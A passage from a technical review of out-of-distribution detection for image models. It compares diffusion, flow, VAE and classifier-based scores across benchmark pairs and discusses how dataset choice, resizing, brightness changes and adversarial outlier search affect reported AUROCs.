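Other researchers still work in pixel space but use the diffusion model differently. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Goodier and Campbell, starts from the observation that the denoising error at faint noise depends mainly on how plain the image is, because faint noise is easy to spot on a smooth surface, whatever the surface belongs to. At heavier noise, the model has to predict what the image is likely to contain.

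Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio uses one model twice:

CCLR = L(noise levels below k) − L(all noise levels)

L is the average error in predicting the noise, weighted toward heavy noise, and a low CCLR indicates an outlier. Suppose a garment has an average error of 0.40 over the fainter half of the noise levels and 0.10 over the heavier half, while a digit has 0.25 and 0.20. Ignoring the weights, the overall error is 0.25 for the garment and 0.225 for the digit, so the digit looks likelier. The CCLR is 0.15 for the garment and 0.025 for the digit, which correctly ranks the digit as more of an outlier.

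On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.784 without the correction to 0.985 with k at half the noise levels and 1.000 with k at a third or less. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, it rose only from 0.941 to at most 0.964, because it was already high without the correction. The 0.941 is puzzling because Goodier and Campbell also plot the errors on this pair and describe them as higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN across the noise levels. Averaging such errors should make SVHN look more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 and put the AUROC well below 0.5. Reversing the direction of the score would turn 0.059 into 0.941, but they do not mention doing so.

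A later paper, *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), reports a far less favourable result for diffusion likelihood. It compares likelihood with several newer scores on twelve pairs, six of which are in the table. The correction in the table is Serrà and colleagues' compressed size. Reconstruction measures how well the model restores an image from various amounts of noise, and EigenScore measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. None of the scores uses class labels.

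| Benchmark pair | Likelihood | Corrected likelihood | Reconstruction | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.552 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.460 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
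| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.992 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Mean of all twelve pairs | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Likelihood is weak in both directions here, without the usual reversal. It scored 0.635 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where Glow and PixelCNN++ scored about 0.98. This suggests that the likelihood estimate was poor, so the figures provide little evidence of what an accurate diffusion likelihood could do.

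### Sensitivity and leftover structure

Reconstruction error can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Javid and colleagues prove that, for an ideal denoiser, the average error on outliers minus the average error on in-distribution images has two parts. One is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, which can be positive or negative. The other measures how badly the model fits the outliers and is never negative. This matches Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's split of the likelihood into entropy and divergence, with ease of denoising corresponding to low entropy.

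The same failure occurs in a one-dimensional version of their example, where in-distribution points lie at −1 or +1 with equal probability and outliers lie at 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, a noisy in-distribution point could often have come from either value, so the ideal denoiser outputs a value in between. Its average squared error is 0.45 on in-distribution points and 0.39 on outliers, but detection requires the outliers to have the higher error. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the errors are 0.07 and 0.63, which is the correct order.

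At the heavier noise, the denoiser is still more sensitive to changes in its input for outliers than for in-distribution points, with an average output slope of 0.61 compared with 0.45. Near 0, a small change in the noisy input moves the output strongly towards −1 or +1. DUO combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error. To measure sensitivity, it shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the strength of the three dominant responses.

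Developers can set it up without outliers by choosing the layer whose sensitivity best separates training images from rotated and flipped copies. In doing so, they assume that a layer sensitive to these changes will also be sensitive to real outliers. Scoring one image takes 0.28 seconds, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore.

On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, DUO scores 0.876 without using labels, close to the MSP's 0.872 in the OpenOOD results. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, DUO scores 0.657, well below the MSP's 0.785. These comparisons are rough because the models and training differ, but they suggest that denoising behaviour does not yet replace class labels when there are many similar classes.

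In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) train a continuous normalizing flow, which turns Gaussian noise into images along smooth paths, and run it backwards on each test image to get a noise vector. If the image comes from the training distribution, the vector should look like thousands of independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They check this with two tests. The first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the distribution of the vector's values with that Gaussian. The second computes the vector's power spectrum, which is the strength of each frequency in it, and divides the standard deviation of those strengths by their mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher if structure from the image remains.

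The spectral test resembles the white noise test of Wang, Dai and colleagues, which looks for correlations in a model's prediction errors. Both detect structure that doesn't affect a vector's Gaussian density, which depends only on the vector's length. Bomatter and colleagues rank each statistic against held-out in-distribution images and use the higher of the two ranks as the outlier score. The threshold has to allow for the two chances of a false alarm. If the statistics are independent, a cutoff at the 95th percentile of each one flags 9.75% of in-distribution images.

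In experiments on telling CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA apart, they report better detection than with likelihood, two-sided likelihood or a density-of-states score. But their theoretical argument concerns whole distributions. The flow is invertible, so every ordinary-looking noise vector corresponds to some image, and an individual outlier may pass both tests.

They also shrank larger images to match smaller ones, because enlarging an image blurs it and a detector can rely on the blur. DiffPath, which uses the speed and curvature of the path between image and noise, apparently did so. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, both DiffPath and DUO score 1.000 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10, but if the CIFAR-10 images were blurred in the same way, those scores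 would be weak evidence that the detectors can tell faces from objects.

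## How the choice of pairs decides the ranking

Likelihood can look fairly good or useless as an outlier score, depending on which outlier sets a paper includes. Likelihood from the Glow model that Serrà and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 1.000 on noise, 0.663 on TinyImageNet and 0.646 on FaceScrub, averaging 0.770. Its average AUROC on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was 0.031.

MSP results on similar sets vary much less. The classifier that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used for Outlier Exposure scored 0.947 on Gaussian noise and 0.918 on SVHN before exposure. The group averages that Zhang and colleagues report in OpenOOD v1.5 imply about 0.889 on TinyImageNet, and Järve and colleagues list 0.931 on MNIST for the softmax with temperature scaling. The lowest score is 0.62 on CelebA faces, from Grathwohl and colleagues' ordinary classifier. These figures average about 0.82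 on noise, TinyImageNet and faces, and about 0.92 on SVHN and MNIST. They come from different networks with different training, so small differences are not meaningful. But the MSP's lead over Glow is about 0.05 on the first group and about 0.9 on the second.

Grathwohl and colleagues report both scores on the same outliers. Averaged over uniform noise and CelebA, Glow's likelihood scores 0.785 and the classifier's MSP 0.795, nearly a tie. Likelihood does better than MSP on noise alone, but on SVHN it scores 0.05, compared with 0.93 for MSP.

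### A complete reversal with one VAE

The ranking of likelihood-based scores can also reverse when the outlier sets change. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) computed several scores with one VAE design trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives each score's average AUROC for each of two groups of three outlier sets. The likelihood ratio uses a second VAE trained on noisy images, as in Ren and colleagues' method, and the correction subtracts the PNG file size.

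| Outlier sets | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Compression-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, LSUN, CelebA | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.473 |
| SVHN, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.040 | 0.553 | 0.962 |

Plain likelihood is best on the first group and worst on the second, while the opposite holds for the compression-corrected score. Much of the difference comes from noise, on which the corrected score reaches only 0.172 with this VAE, although it reached 1.000 with Serrà and colleagues' Glow.

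Choi, Yoon and colleagues also report an overall figure for a mixture of 1,000 images from each of ten outlier sets, on which likelihood has an AUROC of 0.246. A random outlier is equally likely to come from any of the ten sets, so this AUROC is the average of the ten individual values. Five of the sets contain greyscale characters or clothing, to which this VAE assigns very high likelihood. An equal mixture of noise, LSUN and CelebA would give 0.674, so the overall figure depends mainly on which sets are included.

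Averaging can also make two near-perfect separations look like guessing. This VAE's likelihood scores 1.000 on noise and 0.000 on MNIST, after rounding, because almost every noise image has a lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs and almost every digit has a higher one. The mean of the two scores is 0.5, the same as for a detector that ignores the image.

### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

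The developers of ODIN chose its settings on images from the same outlier set that they tested on. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, which appeared in its final form in 2019, propose a protocol with three datasets instead:

1. Train the detector's model on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out source images from a second dataset, such as MNIST.
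3. Measure the detector's accuracy on source test images and equally many images from a third dataset, such as TinyImageNet.
4. Repeat this for all permitted combinations and average the accuracies.

The paper's first version, *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018), points out that using the same outlier dataset for steps 2 and 3 reproduces the protocol of earlier papers.

The source datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs. The outliers came from the other source datasets, notMNIST and two kinds of noise, but not from SVHN. Each method was tested on 308 combinations of three datasets and, for comparison, 46 ordinary pairs. These counts are consistent with four source datasets having eight outlier sets each and the other two having seven. The pair left out was probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nearly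 all their classes.

The methods compared included the MSP, ODIN, PixelCNN++ likelihood, autoencoder reconstruction error, ensembles and nearest neighbours. The simplest was a binary classifier trained to separate the source dataset from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the tuning outliers, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy. The MSP has only a threshold to fit, so the older protocol, which takes the tuning and test outliers from the same dataset, puts it at a disadvantage against more adjustable methods.

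Some rankings stayed the same: a detector based on distance in pixel space to the nearest training image beat the MSP under both protocols. ODIN did best on larger images, but its average accuracy remained below 80%. These accuracies look worse than the AUROCs in other papers partly because accuracy is a stricter measure. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an accuracy of 78% at the best threshold would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86.

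PixelCNN++ did surprisingly badly, in some settings worse than guessing. Poor training is an unlikely cause, at least on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 2.98 bits per dimension, close to the published 2.92. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that its likelihoods are unreliable far from the training data. The reversal on plain images suggests a more specific explanation, because a threshold chosen on one kind of outlier may fail completely on another. Suppose the best threshold for separating CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet flags 60% of the TinyImageNet images and 35% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy is then (60% + 65%)/2 = 62.5%. If the third dataset is MNIST, whose digits all have high likelihood, the same threshold flags none of them, and accuracy falls to (0% + 65%)/2 = 32.5%.

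Shafaei and colleagues also conclude that more accurate classifiers did not detect outliers better, which seems to contradict the link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and detection. The MSP and ODIN worked better with VGG, an older convolutional design, than with a residual network that had a higher average accuracy. But this is weak evidence against the link, because they measured those accuracies on data that included training images, and the difference comes almost entirely from TinyImageNet, where the residual network reached 89.6% and VGG 69.7%. Over the other five datasets, the averages are 96.2% and 96.3%.

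### OpenOOD's groups and their revision

OpenOOD v1.5 also separates tuning outliers from test outliers, but less strictly. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tune on 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that they leave out of the test. For ImageNet, they tune on 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. The tuning classes differ from the test classes, but the test includes other images from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, so tuning can still adapt a method to their style. Tuning does not help the MSP because its AUROC does not depend on any setting.

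For the CIFAR benchmarks, the near-OOD sets contain photographs of objects, and the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that the group found no clear way to divide the sets by content, so they assigned each set according to how well existing detectors performed on it. A detector's lower scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore partly a result of the grouping, and do not by themselves show that outliers are harder to detect when they resemble ImageNet images.

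The groups also changed between versions. In the first version, Yang and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures and Places365 as the far-OOD sets for CIFAR, and version 1.5 replaced Fashion-MNIST with SVHN. The ImageNet groups changed more. The first version's near-OOD group consisted of Species (photographs of organisms), iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 used NINCO and SSB-hard (980 ImageNet-21K classes) as the near-OOD sets, moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, and dropped MNIST and SVHN as outliers for ImageNet.

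Both versions report AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ReAct, one of the methods in the table, limits unusually large activations before computing the score.

| Score | Near-OOD, first version | Near-OOD, v1.5 | Far-OOD, first version | Far-OOD, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.693 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| ReAct | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| ViM | 0.799 | 0.721 | 0.984 | 0.927 |
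| Nearest neighbours | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.980 | 0.902 |

Nearest neighbours beat the MSP by 11.5 points on the first version's near-OOD sets, but the MSP leads by 4.9 points on those of version 1.5. The new outliers may not explain the whole difference, because the tuning procedure also changed and the pretrained weights may have changed too. Tuning can't explain the 6.7-point rise in the MSP's own score, though, because the MSP has nothing to tune.

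Version 1.5 compares 20 methods that work with an already trained classifier, 19 of which have results on the full ImageNet. The MSP, the simplest score, ranks fifth on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, with 0.880. On ImageNet, it ranks higher on the near-OOD sets, whose outliers are harder to detect, than on the far-OOD sets. It comes second and eleventh, respectively, on ImageNet-200, and seventh and fifteenth on the full ImageNet.

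Those ranks are imprecise because some methods have very similar scores. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, seven methods, including the MSP, score between 0.871 and 0.887. Ranks differ more between training datasets. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score, ranks first on both ImageNet groups but sixteenth on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. The nearest-neighbour method ranks first on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets and fifteenth on ImageNet's.

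Neither version of OpenOOD includes results for pixel likelihood under Glow, PixelCNN++, a VAE or a diffusion model. The closest method in version 1.5 is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features. It scores 0.842 and 0.897 on CIFAR-10's near- and far-OOD sets, but only 0.554 and 0.743 on ImageNet's. OpenOOD therefore ranks the MSP only against methods that use a classifier's outputs or features, and gives no direct evidence about how the MSP compares with pixel likelihood.

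The choice of auxiliary outliers also reversed a ranking. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, Outlier Exposure scored below the MSP in the first version (0.764 against 0.869) but above it in version 1.5 (0.948 against 0.880). For the first version, Yang and colleagues used the entire TinyImageNet training set as auxiliary outliers, including images of classes that the classifier was supposed to know, and they concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. Version 1.5 uses 597 ImageNet classes chosen to overlap with neither the CIFAR classes nor the test outliers.

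Training a classifier to be uncertain about its own classes could easily produce the earlier result. Consistent with this, CIFAR-100 accuracy after Outlier Exposure was 51.4% in the first version and 76.8% in version 1.5. The first version's auxiliary images also overlapped with the test outliers. This overlap should have helped Outlier Exposure, so the images of known classes probably did more harm than the AUROC alone indicates.

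Version 1.5 also includes a "full-spectrum" benchmark, which adds corrupted ImageNet photographs, drawings of ImageNet classes and newly collected ImageNet-like photographs to the in-distribution images that a detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues report that this is a significant challenge for all current methods. A detector that treats an unfamiliar style as a sign of an outlier would wrongly flag many of these images.

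### Artefacts from resizing

Zhang and colleagues left the shrunken copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet out of version 1.5. Both had been common outlier sets since the ODIN paper, but they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

Shrinking an image can create such artefacts. To reduce a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels across, a program can average each block of 8 × 8 pixels or keep one pixel from each block. Averaging turns a fine black-and-white pattern into a nearly even grey, whereas keeping single pixels leaves abrupt jumps between black and white. If only the training images were averaged, a detector can flag the outliers because of these jumps rather than because of what the pictures show.

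Enlarging has the opposite effect because it usually blurs an image, and this blur apparently inflated DiffPath's score on CelebA. Pixel likelihood is especially sensitive to both effects because jagged pixels are hard to predict, which lowers the likelihood, and blurred ones are easy to predict, which raises it. The same photographs could therefore look like outliers or very typical images depending on the resizing program.

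The three-dataset protocol does not remove this problem. Shafaei and colleagues resized each outlier set to match the source dataset, so they had to enlarge 28 × 28 digits more than threefold in each direction to use them as outliers for STL-10. PixelCNN++ was too computationally demanding to train on large images, so for that method they shrank TinyImageNet and STL-10 to 32 pixels across. Their autoencoder experiments indicated that these smaller versions are easier problems.

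### Changing the brightness of the outliers

A benchmark set also represents only one kind of lighting, framing and camera. Choi, Yoon and colleagues multiplied the brightness of SVHN and CelebA images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and measured how well a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detected them. They tested the likelihood ratio with four background models, each trained on images altered in a different way. The table below includes two of these models, one trained on images with Gaussian blur and the other on images with random pixels.

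Their own score, ROSE, estimates how much the model's parameters would have to change if the test image joined the training data. For each layer, it is essentially

S(x) = sᵀ F⁻¹ s

where s is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to that layer's parameters and F is the average of ssᵀ over the training images. With a single parameter, S is the squared gradient divided by its training average. An image with a gradient of 6, where the average square is 4, gets a score of 9, whereas training images average 1. The method then normalizes the scores of the layers and takes the largest.

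| Outliers and score | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ratio with blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| SVHN, ratio with random pixels | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| SVHN, ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
| CelebA, ratio with blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| CelebA, ratio with random pixels | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
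| CelebA, ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

The blur-based likelihood ratio separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN well at normal brightness, with an AUROC of 0.947, but it does worse than chance when the SVHN images are 1.8 times as bright. On CelebA, the blur background model is clearly better than the random-pixel one on dark faces and clearly worse on bright ones.

ROSE never falls below 0.77 in this table, but the same VAE and score reach only 0.526 on LSUN, so stability under changes in brightness does not extend to every outlier set. The test also changes more than brightness, since multiplying pixel values by 0.2 reduces the contrast to a fifth and multiplying them by 1.8 turns many light areas completely white. Both make an image plainer, which could account for some of the change in the scores. However, photographing a house number at night or in glaring sunlight has similar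 effects, and a deployed detector would still have to flag the image.

### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the outlier variations that each detector handled worst. They tested 14 detectors for CIFAR-10, most of which had near-perfect scores on SVHN, and varied the outliers in three ways. One method rotates, shifts, scales or shears an image, another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and the third generates new house numbers or faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the outlier set.

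A vector z describes each alteration, g(z) is the resulting image, and f is the detector's outlier score. The search draws values of z from the distribution

p(z) ∝ exp(−f(g(z)) / T)

which favours images with low outlier scores. At every step, it proposes a small random change to z. It always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets it escape from local minima. At the setting T = 1, a change that raises the score by one standard deviation has a 37% chance of acceptance. After 2,000 steps, the method keeps the image with the lowest outlier score.

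The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors. ATOM is a classifier trained on difficult auxiliary outliers, and CSI combines several scores based on features learned without labels.

| Detector | SVHN, original | SVHN, moved | SVHN, recoloured | SVHN, generated | CelebA, original | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.542 | 0.036 |
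| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.639 | 0.053 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| MSP after Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |

The last four detectors score within half a point of each other on the original SVHN images, but range from 0.169 to 0.893 on generated house numbers. CSI is by far the best on generated house numbers, but it falls below chance on generated faces, where ATOM and Outlier Exposure remain above 0.73. CSI may resist moved and recoloured images because it was trained with similar transformations.

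Likelihood had already failed on SVHN, so the CelebA result is more informative. There, PixelCNN++'s score fell from 0.639 to 0.003 after recolouring. The search found blurry images with large areas of one colour, which is consistent with the fact that pixel likelihood is known to be higher for plain images. Ordinary face photographs include few such images, so testing on them doesn't reveal this weakness.

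The worst image also matters to someone who must never accept an outlier. The generated house number that best fooled the classifier with Outlier Exposure received a lower outlier score than about 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The one that best fooled CSI scored lower than about 31% of them.

These results come from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Even if only 1% of an image's variations fooled a detector, 2,000 independent tries would almost certainly find one. The results also do not show how an ordinary classifier scored by MSP would compare with Glow or PixelCNN++ under the same search, because every classifier that Yoon and colleagues scored by MSP had received special training against outliers.

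The failures were often specific to one type of detector. Images that fooled one classifier tended to fool others with similar training, but Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected the worst cases found for the other. Combining the two might resist more variations, though an attacker could search for images that fool both.

### Reading a published table

On CIFAR-100 vs shrunken TinyImageNet, ODIN raised the AUROC of Liang and colleagues' DenseNet by 20 points over the MSP. The gain comes from one network, on one of the two outlier sets that OpenOOD v1.5 later excluded for artefacts, with settings chosen on images from that same set. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.799 for ODIN and 0.803 for the MSP on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, which include TinyImageNet without the artefacts. They used a ResNet-18, so the network may explain part of the difference, but the way Liang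 and colleagues obtained the gain was already a reason to expect it to shrink.

Judging a small gap between detectors requires knowing how much their scores vary across training runs. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, OpenOOD version 1.5 reports a standard deviation in AUROC over three training runs of 1.85 points for ODIN and 0.25 for the MSP. The first version ran each method only once.

The training recipe can matter as much as the detection score. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, training with AugMix, a way of varying the training images, raised the MSP from 0.760 to 0.775. ReAct scored 0.774 without AugMix, so a paper could reverse the order of two methods by giving its own better training than the baseline. When both use AugMix, ReAct is ahead again, at 0.799.

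The same column heading can also refer to different measures. Yang and colleagues use FPR95 for the share of outliers that a detector accepts, whereas version 1.5 uses it for the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags.

If a paper pools its outlier datasets, the larger ones count for more in the AUROC. SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879. OpenOOD averages the two AUROCs equally, whereas pooling the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight. A detector that scored 0.70 on SSB-hard and 0.90 on NINCO would have an average AUROC of 0.80 but a pooled AUROC of 0.72.

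For a particular application, the result on the outliers most similar to those it will encounter is more useful than either kind of average. For example, someone who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to reject faces would learn more from Grathwohl and colleagues' result on CelebA than from the same classifier's much better result on house numbers.
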